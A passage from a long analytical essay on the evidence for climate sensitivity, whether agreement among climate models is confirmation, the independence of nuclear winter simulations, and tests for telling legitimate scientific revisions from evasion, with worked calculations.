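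Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, instead compared the average size of the imbalance in 30 models with measurements for 2001 to 2025, and 13 models matched. More sensitive models tended to have a larger imbalance, and those with a sensitivity between 3 and 5 °C fitted best. Only 10 of the 30 matched how fast the imbalance had grown.

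Both studies count against a sensitivity near 2 °C and are compatible with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. They are weaker evidence about where in the range the true value lies, because they rely on models that mostly fail to reproduce the growth of the imbalance. An error shared by the models could shift the answer.

The growing imbalance is also the main physical reason to think that warming has accelerated. The 2025 edition of the annual report described by CleanTechnica put human-caused warming at about 0.27 °C per decade, compared with about 0.2 °C in the late twentieth century. Bimpiri and colleagues discuss less aerosol cooling due to cleaner air, high climate sensitivity and natural variability as possible causes. If cleaner air is responsible, warming could accelerate even with moderate sensitivity, because the forcing has grown faster.

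James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that aerosols had been hiding more warming than the IPCC assumed, and that climate sensitivity is about 4.5 °C. The logic is the same as in the calculation from the temperature record, where a smaller net forcing implied a higher sensitivity. Other researchers found that aerosols had contributed little to the recent trend. Better measurements could settle this, but Vrouwenvelder warns in *Climate change could be more severe than previously predicted* that several of the satellites that measure Earth's energy imbalance are due for retirement.

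### Predictions made in advance

Arrhenius expected carbon dioxide to warm land more than sea, and high latitudes more than the tropics. Between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, land warmed by about 1.6 °C and the sea surface by about 0.9 °C. Since 1979, the Arctic has warmed three to four times as fast as the global average, faster than most models simulated.

These two patterns are good evidence that scientists understand how the surface responds, but they are weak evidence about the cause of the warming, since a brighter Sun would also melt Arctic ice and warm dry land faster than water. But a brighter Sun would warm the stratosphere, whereas more carbon dioxide would cool it while warming the ground, as Manabe and Wetherald calculated in 1967. Ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet light, and carbon dioxide cools it by radiating heat to space, so more carbon dioxide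 means more cooling. Since regular satellite measurements began in 1979, the upper stratosphere has cooled by roughly half a degree per decade. Ozone loss caused some of the cooling, especially lower in the stratosphere, but cannot account for all of it.

Several other observations could have refuted the mechanism or shown that it was not causing the warming. Laboratories could have found that carbon dioxide does not absorb infrared. The oceans could have lost heat as the air warmed, which would have meant that the sea was warming the air. Instead, they took up 91% of the energy the Earth gained. Forster and colleagues also calculated from the forcing and the warming that the planet should have gained 340 zettajoules between 1971 and 2018 (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules). Observations, mostly of the oceans, gave 284. The two figures agree within their uncertainties, but these are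 wide enough to make this a fairly easy test.

### The Department of Energy's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The energy secretary had chosen its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all known as critics of mainstream climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency cited their work when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

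*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a 2025 report by five researchers for the US Department of Energy, accepts that carbon dioxide warms the climate and focuses on how much. It says that models offer "little guidance" because their estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide run from 1.8 to 5.7 °C, and that data-based methods give a lower and narrower range. It also argues that models exaggerate recent warming, and that warming may do less economic damage than commonly believed.

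The range of 1.8 to 5.7 °C fairly describes the models, but it greatly overstates how uncertain the sensitivity is, because the IPCC had stopped using it as evidence four years earlier. The argument for lower values is more serious. In 2022 the statistician Nicholas Lewis reanalysed the evidence of Sherwood and colleagues and got a central estimate of about 2.2 °C, though the satellite study by Myhre and colleagues has since made values that low harder to defend.

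Even a sensitivity of 2.2 °C would do more to delay the warming than to prevent it. With a sensitivity of 3 °C, the Earth is committed to 3 °C of warming from carbon dioxide once the concentration doubles from 280 to 560 parts per million. With 2.2 °C, that happens at

280 × 2^(3 ÷ 2.2) ≈ 720 parts per million

Uncertainty about the size of the warming affects how quickly emissions need to fall, but it is no reason to expect the warming to be harmless, because it could also exceed 3 °C.

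Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp brought together more than 85 scientists, who replied in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five authors of citing studies selectively and misrepresenting them. Hausfather, who had argued for giving the hot models less weight, complained that the five authors had used a single supplementary figure from one of his studies to cast doubt on past models. The study overall found that those models had predicted global warming well. Kornhuber et al. likewise write that successive generations of models predicted the global average accurately.

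In a separate review that month, the National Academies called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". That judgement is about whether there is harm, and the amount is still open to argument. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding in February 2026, mainly on legal grounds.

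## Does agreement among climate models show that they are right?

All of today's climate models predict warming when carbon dioxide doubles, although some predict three times as much as others. Climate scientists often treat such agreement as evidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, found 118 articles in six leading journals that relied on agreement among models, and objected that climate scientists had largely ignored what it means. Agreement is hard to interpret because the models share physics, computer code and even developers, so they may also share mistakes. Nuclear winter researchers also appeal to agreement, but among far fewer models.

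### The argument from robustness

Every model simplifies, so any one result could come from a simplification rather than from how the world works. Researchers can check this by building other models with different simplifications. If all the models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications that differ between them. Philosophers call this check robustness analysis.

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins treated agreement among models as evidence when he asked whether species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions if their surroundings are unpredictable. Several models with different mathematics gave the same answer, and Levins concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

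Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true conclusion only if at least one of the models is true. Modellers usually know that all their models are false in some respect, and the models may agree because of a shared false assumption. Orzack and Sober also complained that robustness analysis seemed to confirm claims without any observation.

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, answered that modellers should look for the common structure that produces the common result. A standard example comes from ecology. The Volterra principle holds that a pesticide which kills both an insect pest and its predators tends to leave more of the pest than before. In the simplest model, the average numbers are

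prey = m ÷ (a × b)
predators = r ÷ a

where r is how fast the prey multiply, a is how easily predators catch them, b is how many new predators each catch supports, and m is the predators' death rate. The pesticide raises m and lowers r, so the prey increase and the predators decline.

This model lets the prey multiply without limit, which is false. Suppose the habitat can support only K prey. The formula for the prey stays the same, and the one for the predators becomes

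predators = (r ÷ a) × (1 − prey ÷ K)

The pesticide still increases the prey and reduces the predators. The result therefore comes from how predators and prey depend on each other, which both models include, and not from the false assumption of unlimited growth.

The ecologist has learned that, other things being equal, a general pesticide favours the prey if predators and prey depend on each other in this way. Only fieldwork can show whether a particular pest and its predators do. This answers part of Orzack and Sober's complaint, because researchers use observations to test whether the condition holds.

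### Three views of climate models

Wendy Parker is the best-known sceptic on this question. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), she looked for conditions under which agreement on a prediction would make it likely to be true, or at least justify more confidence in it. She concluded that scientists cannot show that today's climate models meet any of them. For example, they would need to know that at least one model in the set was adequate for the question, or that the models' errors were independent.

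One of the arguments Parker considers treats models like the members of a jury. Suppose that 30 models each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a region will get wetter, and that their errors are independent. If all 30 predict more rain, and the odds were even beforehand, the odds in favour of more rain become

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^30 ≈ 190,000 to 1

Climate scientists would not bet on regional rainfall at such odds. If the 30 models provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds would be about 3 to 1.

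Parker's conclusion concerns agreement alone and leaves open whether a prediction has other support. Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, considers the support for the causal core that a group of models shares. For global warming, this core is the effect of greenhouse gases on the Earth's heat. Laboratory measurements support it directly, and models that share it but differ elsewhere have reproduced many observations, including the warming of the twentieth century. In Lloyd's view, this varied evidence supports the core, which in turn supports the models' predictions. Lehtinen (2018), in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, adds that agreement can make more evidence relevant. If two models derive the same warming from the same core, a test that one has passed also supports the other's result.

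Parker wants a set of models that is as varied as possible, while Lloyd wants models that share something important. They can both be right, because Parker is asking how much agreement adds to the support for a prediction and Lloyd is asking whether a type of model deserves trust.

The evidence Lloyd cites supports the mechanism much better than it supports any estimate of how strong it is, because models with very different climate sensitivities can reproduce the same past warming if they also differ in how much polluted air cools the Earth.

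*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) offers a more practical test, in which a new model adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the earlier results. The botanist Robert Brown did something similar in 1827, after seeing tiny particles from pollen jiggle in water. They might have moved because they were alive. Testing another kind of pollen could not have ruled that out, so Brown tried powdered glass and minerals, which jiggled too.

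As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a modeller thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is real, a 30% chance that one cloud formula is responsible, and a 20% chance that it comes from an error in every existing model. A model with a different cloud formula then gives the same result, which had only a 10% chance of happening if the first formula were responsible. The three probabilities become about 68%, 4% and 27%. The modeller is right to be more confident in the result, but the chance of a shared error has also gone up because the new model could not test for it.

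Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the evidence comes from models. Brown's experiment does differ from a modeller's in an important way, because powdered glass removes life from the experiment altogether, whereas a modeller who takes out one imperfect cloud formula has to replace it with another.

Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that it can also be informative when a result disappears after a model is changed. When the Livermore team simulated a fire without the heat of condensation, the soot stopped much lower. That run was more informative about what lifts smoke than another run that produced the same result would have been.

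### Global warming and regional rainfall

The conclusion that carbon dioxide causes global warming is well supported on all three views. Because this conclusion doesn't rest on agreement among models alone, Parker's argument doesn't undermine it. It has the direct and varied support that Lloyd asks for. Researchers have also ruled out several rival explanations of the kind Schupbach has in mind. For example, the warming might have been a side effect of modelling the atmosphere as a single column, but it persisted when modellers added winds, oceans and continents.

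Climate models agree much less about rainfall in a particular region. Hirasawa (2026), in *Uncertainty in Regional Monsoon Responses to Solar Radiation Modification Is Often Greater*, compared four models in six monsoon regions. With moderate greenhouse gas emissions and no intervention, the rainy season became wetter in most regions. Hirasawa then simulated three schemes for holding the world's temperature steady by reflecting sunlight. Two added reflective particles to the stratosphere, and one brightened clouds over the sea. For most regions and measures of rainfall, the results differed more between models than between schemes. South Asia was the main exception.

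Parker's doubts apply in full to projections of where rain will fall. Lloyd's approach doesn't help much either, because these projections depend on the greenhouse effect, but also on winds and on simplified formulas for storms, which have less independent support. The projections also do poorly on Schupbach's test, because changing the model often changes the answer, so the model's own assumptions may still explain the result.

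Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that philosophers have wrongly blamed the models when reasoning from their agreement fails. According to Dethier, agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only if the hypotheses exclude one another. "The Earth will warm" and "the Earth will not warm" exclude one another, so agreement can help decide between them. But "the monsoon will bring more rain" is compatible with "the monsoon will bring more rain because it will last longer", and models that agree rainfall will increase may disagree about why. In Hirasawa's simulations, the length of the season was most often the main cause of a change in rainfall, but the contribution from heavier rain on wet days varied more from model to model.

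### How many independent models are there?

Nobody can draw a random sample of plausible climate models, as a polling company can from a list of voters, because nobody has a list of all the plausible models. An ensemble usually consists of whatever models the world's research centres have built and are able to run. Parker (2010) explains in *Whose Probabilities?* that scientists use ensembles to take account of uncertainty, but that they cannot yet investigate it comprehensively.

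Many of the models are also related. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman compared the temperature and rainfall patterns that different models produced, and used the similarities to draw a family tree. Most models closely resembled their predecessors. Some also resembled models from other centres that shared code with them. Norway's model, for instance, used an atmospheric component from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, and Australia's used one from the British Meteorological Office.

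A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Averaging the results of several models reduces the error, but less so if their errors tend to go the same way. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then n models reduce the error only as much as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For thirty models with a correlation of 0.3, that is

30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.3) = 30 ÷ 9.7 ≈ 3.1

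Averaging 30 models would reduce the typical error to 18% of a single model's error if their errors were independent. With a correlation of about 0.3 between the models' errors, averaging reduces it only to 57%.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 models | Worth of 30 models | Most that any number of models can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
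| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, going from 10 models to 30 adds less than half as much information as one independent model would. Adding a single model with unrelated errors would provide more information than adding another hundred of the same kind.

Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated the effective number of independent climate models in 2011 from errors in simulating the twentieth-century climate. They found that 24 models were equivalent to about eight independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.09 between the models' errors. They also found similarities between models from unrelated centres, so removing closely related models from an ensemble would only partly solve the problem of shared errors.

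Such estimates may not apply to forecasts, because nobody yet knows what errors the models will make about the year 2100. Also, r measures the correlation between *errors*. Models agree on how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared because laboratories have measured it, and this agreement is no reason to count them as one model. But models can make the same error without sharing code. For example, few models of any ancestry reproduced the weak warming of the eastern Pacific in recent decades.

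### From a hand calculation to a full simulation

In 2005 the climate scientist Isaac Held described another way to gain confidence. He worried that the largest models had become so complicated that their developers could not explain the models' behavior. Biologists learn about people by studying simpler organisms that evolution has provided, such as bacteria, fruit flies and mice. Held argued that climate scientists need to build their own equivalent, a hierarchy of simpler models that many researchers study for years.

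A result that appears at every level, from a hand calculation to a full simulation, has an advantage over one that thirty large models share. A person can check each step of the hand calculation, which shares no computer code with the simulation. Adding one process at a time also shows which one changes the answer. Warming from carbon dioxide appears at each level, including the previous section's hand calculation and the single-column model of 1967. Even so, the levels can share a physical assumption. Modellers held relative humidity constant as the air warmed in the single-column model. Later models calculated humidity, and it stayed roughly constant in them too.

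The world's total rainfall makes a good example because the obvious answer is wrong. Air near the surface can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so rainfall might seem likely to increase by 7% as well. But vapour releases heat when it condenses, and the air has to radiate that heat away. About 1,000 kg of rain and snow falls on an average square metre in a year, and each kilogram has released about 2.5 million joules. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives

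1,000 × 2,500,000 ÷ 31,500,000 ≈ 79 watts per square metre

For each degree of warming, the air radiates away only about 2 watts per square metre more, so rainfall can increase by only about

2 ÷ 79 ≈ 2.5% per degree

The next level is a simulation of a small patch of atmosphere without continents, seasons or large-scale winds. Nadir Jeevanjee and David Romps ran such simulations in 2018 and developed a theory to explain why rainfall increases by 2 to 3% per degree. Full climate models, at the top level, give an increase of 1 to 3%. The lower figures arise partly because extra carbon dioxide itself makes it harder for the air to lose heat.

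The simplest models in the hierarchy can't predict regional rainfall. The energy calculation works for the whole planet because the planet can lose heat only to space. Winds can carry heat and moisture into or out of a region, so there is no comparable calculation for the Sahel or northern Australia. Only the full models can estimate rainfall in such places, and they disagree.

### Nuclear winter in the hierarchy

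The cooling from high-altitude soot does well in such a hierarchy. Take the 5 Tg of soot in the standard India–Pakistan war. Spread evenly, it removes at least 7% of the sunlight that would otherwise pass through. The Earth normally absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, so the loss is

240 × 0.07 ≈ 17 watts per square metre

Over a year this adds up to about 530 million joules per square metre. Cooling a cubic metre of water by one degree takes away about 4.2 million joules. If the lost heat comes out of the top 100 metres of the sea, the cooling after a year is

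530 ÷ (4.2 × 100) ≈ 1.3 °C

The full models gave largest coolings of 1.25 and 1.6 °C. The close match is partly luck, because a layer of 50 metres would have given 2.5 °C. The calculation also leaves out that some soot falls to the ground and that a cooler Earth loses less heat to space. But it shows that a cooling of about a degree is not just a product of the computer code.

Robock and colleagues recount in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023) that the next two models, the TTAPS column model and Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's three-dimensional model, both produced a nuclear winter from much thicker smoke. Later models gave considerably different amounts of cooling, but the surface still cooled, apart from a brief summer warming in the Canadian model.

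The amount of soot isn't supported by a similar hierarchy of models. In most of these calculations, simple or complex, researchers enter it as an input.

### How separate are the nuclear winter studies?

In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) write that several other climate modelling groups have simulated similar amounts of smoke and seen similar results, citing four studies. Toon and Robock helped to write one of them, the study by Mills and colleagues. Another, by Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, found no effect on average global climate when little fuel burned. The third is the British study, in which a separate group at the University of Exeter used a separate model, the UK Earth System Model, but simulated a different war, at the Ukraine–Russia border. The fourth, the 2013 study by Stenke and colleagues in Zurich, is the closest to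 an independent repetition.

Some of the models were also developed from others. The table covers six studies of the war with 100 small bombs, including one from 2016 by Pausata and colleagues in Stockholm.

| Study | Climate model | Origin of its atmosphere | Soot | Starting height of the soot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | ModelE | NASA | Mainly 5 Tg | Assumed |
| Stenke and colleagues | SOCOL | Germany | 1–12 Tg | Assumed |
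| Mills and colleagues | WACCM4 | NCAR | 5 Tg | Assumed |
| Pausata and colleagues | NorESM | NCAR | 5 Tg | Assumed |
| Reisner and colleagues | WACCM4 | NCAR | 3.7 Tg | From a fire simulation |
| Wagman and colleagues | E3SM | NCAR | Varied with the fuel | From fire simulations |

Four of the six studies used an atmospheric model that NCAR developed or one that descends from it. If the errors of all six had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, together they would provide less evidence than two independent studies. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. The simulations differ noticeably in how long the soot lasts, which suggests that the models are not near-copies.

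The inputs are a bigger problem. Robock, Mills and Pausata all used 5 Tg from the estimate by Toon's group. If that estimate is wrong, it is wrong in all three studies, so the correlation for this error is 1 and the formula gives

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 1) = 1

The two main runs of the large war also share their 150 Tg of soot, and Robock is an author of both studies.

In a funding proposal to the foundation Open Philanthropy, Robock and Toon described the surprising results for small wars as the work of their own team, which included many of the people who had pioneered the field in the 1980s. Later research on the consequences often starts from the same few simulations. For instance, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates deaths from skin cancer using existing runs with 5 and 150 Tg. Reusing runs is reasonable and saves a great deal of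 computing time, but the resulting papers should not be counted as new support for the climate result.

Cheung and colleagues simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot with a Canadian model, which added independent evidence because its developers had built it separately. But the team released the soot between about 9 and 13.5 km, "as in previous studies". They also assumed that the soot attracted water from the start, which makes it easier for rain to remove and may help explain why so much of it disappeared in the first year.

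This agreement supports a conditional of the kind Weisberg described: if several teragrams of soot reach the upper troposphere or stratosphere, the Earth's surface will cool for years. The support is good because the cooling persists across three families of models and can be estimated by hand. But the agreement isn't evidence about whether a war would put that much soot there. The studies by Reisner and Wagman are more useful on that question because they simulated the fires.

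### A comparison project for nuclear war

Model intercomparison projects are a standard way for climate scientists to find out why models differ. In each one, many groups run the same case with the same inputs and publish the results side by side. In the *Volcanic Forcings Model Intercomparison Project*, for example, every model receives the same volcanic forcing, so any differences come from the models and from natural variability. Researchers have organised more than 30 such projects on subjects from sea ice to El Niño.

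In its 2025 review, the National Academies committee recommended that US agencies organise a series of model comparison projects for nuclear war. The first would cover weapons, urban fuel, fire, emissions and the rise of smoke. The next would compare climate models, and later ones would cover ecosystems, crops and food supplies. Each project would work out the lowest and highest plausible results and pass a range of fixed inputs to the next. A crop modeller could then study how harvests respond to a given cooling without also having to guess how cities would burn.

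The order matters, because a project that compared only climate models would mostly improve one of the best-understood parts of the chain. It would still fill some gaps, such as in predictions for the ocean, which rely on a single Earth system model. Comparing fire models would be more valuable, provided that researchers also tested them against real fires, since the models could agree with each other and still be wrong.

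The committee's plan also has a weakness. The lowest and highest results don't show which is more likely, and someone planning for a war or a famine needs to know that too.

No such series appears to have begun, and key US federal agencies still do not fund the research, according to Robock, Xia and Mian. Some private money is available, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, supported the Canadian study. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a blog post that also calls for a comparison project, suggests several attempts to reproduce the existing climate simulations as a cheaper minimum.

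The public reviews of the Canadian study show how hard it is to compare models without an agreed set of cases. Robock, one of the reviewers, complained that Cheung and colleagues called for model comparisons but had not used the 5, 15, 27 and 37 Tg of soot from an earlier study, so nobody could compare the results directly. He also asked why the soot disappeared so quickly. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the team had run most of its cases only three times, too few to separate the soot's effect from ordinary variations in the weather with much confidence. The reviewer also doubted that extra infrared had caused the summer warming, because the loss of sunlight was at least twice as large. The team replied to both reviews in April 2026. Running the same cases in a different model could test whether the summer warming is real or peculiar to the Canadian model.

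## When is it legitimate to revise an estimate and keep the claim?

Nuclear winter researchers and climate scientists have changed their figures many times and kept their main claims. Critics of nuclear winter often see this as evasion, while climate scientists regard their own revisions as ordinary progress. The philosophy of science and the history of both fields suggest five tests for telling evasion from progress.

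### Five tests

1. *Was the changed number an input that the mechanism did not need?* This test comes from Lakatos's distinction between a core and a belt. Soot blocks sunlight whether a city holds 10 or 160 kg of fuel per square metre, so a new figure for fuel doesn't affect the mechanism. But if soot turned out to trap as much infrared as it blocked sunlight, the ground would not cool, and the mechanism itself would be wrong.

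2. *Did new measurements or better modelling force the change?* Popper objected to changes made only to rescue a theory. The Kuwait fires and the hot climate models are examples of changes with a better reason. Hobbs and Radke measured the soot from an aircraft, and the IPCC compared the models with past temperatures.

3. *Did the change predict something that researchers later checked?* Lakatos required this, and the discovery of Neptune is the standard example. The test matters most when a change protects a claim. Scientists who lower an estimate because the evidence is against it are making a concession, which needs less support of this kind.

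4. *Did the public conclusion shrink when the number did?* Lakatos and Popper wrote about theories, not public warnings, so this test comes from the history of nuclear winter. The expected cooling fell between 1983 and 1990, but Sagan's advice on nuclear arsenals hardly changed.

5. *Had anyone named a result that would count against the mechanism?* This is Popper's demand. Climate science meets it well, because Manabe and Wetherald calculated in 1967 that more carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere, and measurements could have shown the opposite.

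Nuclear winter researchers were less explicit about what evidence would count against their claims. The ecologist George Woodwell, who co-wrote the biologists' 1983 paper, defended the field in a 1986 letter to The Christian Science Monitor, *Scientists on nuclear winter*. He wrote that the hypothesis could be tested globally only "by having a nuclear war". That is true of the whole chain from weapons to famine, but the mechanism can be partly tested without a war. In a 2010 review, Robock compared parts of the theory with nights, winters, dust storms on Mars, volcanic eruptions and forest fires. If the land under the thick Kuwaiti smoke had stayed as warm as usual, that would have been strong evidence against the mechanism.

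### Five revisions

| Revision | Only an input? | Forced by evidence? | Later check? | Did the conclusion follow? | Result named that could refute the mechanism? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower peak cooling after 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Implied, seldom stated | Mostly passes |
| Longer duration after 2007 | Partly | Yes, by better models | Partly | It went further than the evidence | Implied, seldom stated | Mixed |
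| Move to smaller wars | Yes | Partly | No | No | Implied, seldom stated | Fails as a defence of the 1983 claim |
| Narrower range of climate sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Less weight for hot models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Passes for global temperature, mixed for regions |

Estimates of cooling fell after 1986 because models accounted for oceans and trapped infrared radiation, and because estimates of smoke were smaller. Thompson and Schneider had worked on some of the more severe simulations, and they published the milder results themselves. The TTAPS group also accepted less cooling in 1990. Scientists should concede errors this way, though Sagan still wanted deep cuts in arsenals for the same reason as before.

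The revision to a longer duration is harder to judge. Models that extend higher into the atmosphere justified it, and wildfire smoke has since risen as the theory predicted, but nobody has seen soot stay up for years. How long soot lasts also depends partly on self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the soot and makes it rise, so the revision changed more than an input.

The public claim then went too far. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, published in the magazine *Physics Today*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) wrote that the predictions of the 1980s "were, if anything, underestimates". In a blog post, *It's not dead it's just hibernating* (2016), Russell Seitz, a long-standing critic of the theory, compared this with a remark from the 2007 study of a large war. The 2007 modellers had written that they made no detailed new study of smoke and dust, and had chosen amounts that kept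 their results comparable with earlier work. They had therefore shown that a given amount of smoke could cool the Earth for longer than TTAPS thought, but not that a war would produce that much smoke, the part of the prediction that researchers had revised downwards.

Seitz also attacked the move to smaller wars. His 2011 letter to *Nature*, reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, contrasted Robock's single-digit cooling with the 1983 figure of about −25 °C. The comparison is misleading for a large war because the 1983 figure was a temperature that the land would reach, while Robock's figures are average drops for the whole planet, including the oceans. In the 2007 simulation of a large war, parts of Eurasia still cooled by more than 30 °C.

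Seitz has a better case about the small war. A drop of 1.25 °C is a different prediction from months of frozen ground, and it can't confirm the earlier one. Robock acknowledged the difference in 2010, writing that a war between India and Pakistan "would not produce winter conditions in the summer". The danger was now lost harvests. The SCOPE study had already warned in 1985 that a slightly colder summer could starve a billion people, so Robock didn't invent that argument to save the theory. The warning about small wars is still best treated as a new claim, and it needs its own evidence about soot from burning cities.

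Narrowing the estimated range of climate sensitivity looks legitimate because several kinds of evidence made the change necessary and the range shrank at both ends. The central estimate stayed near 3 °C, so there was no reason to weaken the main public conclusion. The most suspicious step was using the "pattern effect" to explain away low estimates, but satellite data have since given that explanation some support.

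The IPCC gave the hot models less weight after seeing their results, when such choices are open to bias. But it based the decision on observations, and the result was lower projected warming. People who wanted to exaggerate the warming would have left the hot models at full weight. The case for giving these models less weight is weaker for regional heat and rainfall, where a model that warms too fast may still be useful.

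Another revision resembles an attempt to rescue the theory, because it explains why a failed forecast should not count against nuclear winter. After the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low, Georgiy Stenchikov and colleagues simulated the plumes and found in 2006 that smoke from a single oil well mixes with too much clean air to rise far, while smoke from a city-sized fire would rise much higher. The revision therefore also predicts that large fires will send smoke high into the atmosphere. The wildfires of 2017 and 2020 partly support this, although thunderstorms did much of the lifting. The simulation left out the removal of smoke by rain, and nobody has checked the prediction on a burning city. Sagan accepted that the forecast itself had failed, writing in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

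### What became of the warhead threshold?

In 1983 Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. Thompson and Schneider rejected the idea of a threshold in 1986, but Sagan and Turco kept it and considered a lower figure. Rueter and Kalil quote them as saying that if research put the threshold at about 100 weapons each, the world should "move quickly from minimum sufficiency to abolition". Sagan and Turco's *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* (1993) still called for massive reductions and added a concern about new nuclear states.

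Later researchers mostly estimated the effects of particular wars instead. Even so, 100 weapons became a familiar figure. Toon and colleagues described a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs as a worldwide threat and one with a few thousand weapons as catastrophic. A paper in the journal *Safety* proposed that no country should keep more than 100 warheads, because using more would cool the climate enough to harm that country's own people. Robock concluded that the only sure way to prevent the climatic effects was to get rid of nuclear weapons.

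It may look as if better science had lowered the threshold from about 1,000 weapons to 100. But the definition of a catastrophe had changed too. Sagan's threshold was about 100 Tg of smoke, while the later warning was about 5 Tg of soot. At the illustrative rate of 0.05 Tg for each small bomb, those amounts would take

100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 bombs
5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 bombs

The comparison is rough because smoke is only partly soot. Still, much of the drop could come from counting a smaller cooling as a catastrophe. That may be reasonable, since crops fail long before the ground freezes, but anyone who quotes the lower number should mention that it refers to a smaller cooling.

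Members of the National Academies committee gave no threshold in 2025, though they expected global effects only from the larger wars.

### What became of the extinction claim?

The biologists wrote in 1983 that human extinction could not "be excluded". Some public statements went much further. According to *It's not dead it's just hibernating*, Paul Ehrlich, their paper's lead author, told a radio audience to expect reports of people dying of thirst at the equator because all the water had frozen.

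Thompson and Schneider called extinction vanishingly unlikely in 1986. Luke Oman, a co-author of the 2007 simulations, later gave the most direct estimate from a nuclear winter researcher. He put the chance that 150 Tg of soot would kill everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, based on humans having survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, put the chance of extinction from a full-scale war below 1%. Ladish thought that with existing weapons only the change in climate, not blast or radiation, could plausibly kill everyone, but that much larger arsenals might raise the risk.

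Others kept more of the original claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts that most people and large animals would starve in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. In 2022 Kunio Kaiho of Tohoku University estimated that a major nuclear war would wipe out 40 to 50% of animal species, which would be a mass extinction, but a smaller one than the biologists had called likely. Neither prediction implies human extinction. Even if more than 5 billion people died, as Xia and colleagues estimated, a large number would survive.

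The mechanism behind the extinction claim has also changed. The forum post *[LINK] Nuclear winter* says the danger to the species comes from the collapse of society rather than directly from the cold, because collapse could leave small, isolated groups that might never recover. This could be true, but climate models provide almost no evidence for or against it. One reader guessed that the chance of such a collapse after a nuclear winter was between 1 and 10%, and another replied that the claim needed "additional justification".

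Taken literally, the biologists' sentence has survived, because even a chance of 1 in 100,000 does not exclude extinction. It survives because it says so little. Sagan's argument from future generations has a similar problem. Sagan counted 500 trillion people still to come, so at Oman's lowest estimate the expected loss from such a war would be

500 trillion × 1/100,000 = 5 billion people

If the estimated chance of extinction fell by another factor of ten, the expected loss would still be 500 million. This kind of argument does badly on the fourth test because its conclusion stays alarming however far the probability falls. The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere else, and there is little of it for extinction.

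### The problem with a conditional claim

Almost everyone in the dispute, including the Los Alamos team, accepts that if enough soot reaches the stratosphere, the ground will cool. A defender of nuclear winter can answer any criticism of the smoke estimates by retreating to this claim, which is true but by itself gives no reason to fear a particular war.

The danger depends on a product:

chance of severe cooling = chance of war × chance that the war puts enough soot high enough × chance that this soot causes severe cooling

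Suppose that a war has begun and that the last factor, the chance that enough soot would cause severe cooling, is 95%. The overall chance of severe cooling is then about 48% if the chance of enough soot is 50%, and about 2% if the chance of enough soot is 2%. Better climate models could raise the last factor to 99% and hardly change either result.

The hardest objection to keeping a mechanism while revising the numbers is that no result about cities and fires can refute the claim that a large amount of soot would cool the ground. This objection applies even if every revision was honest. The claim would still be true if researchers found that burning cities produce hardly any soot, so its survival for forty years is no evidence that the warning of nuclear winter is right. To defend the warning, researchers need to name results that would make them withdraw it. For example, fire models that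 had correctly reproduced the Hamburg firestorm might show that nearly all the soot from modern cities stays low enough for rain to remove.

Climate science also has a conditional at its centre: if carbon dioxide rises, the Earth warms. But instruments have measured the rise. Carbon dioxide has gone from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420, which is already more than half a doubling. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the eventual warming from that increase alone is

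3 × log₂(420 ÷ 280) ≈ 1.8 °C

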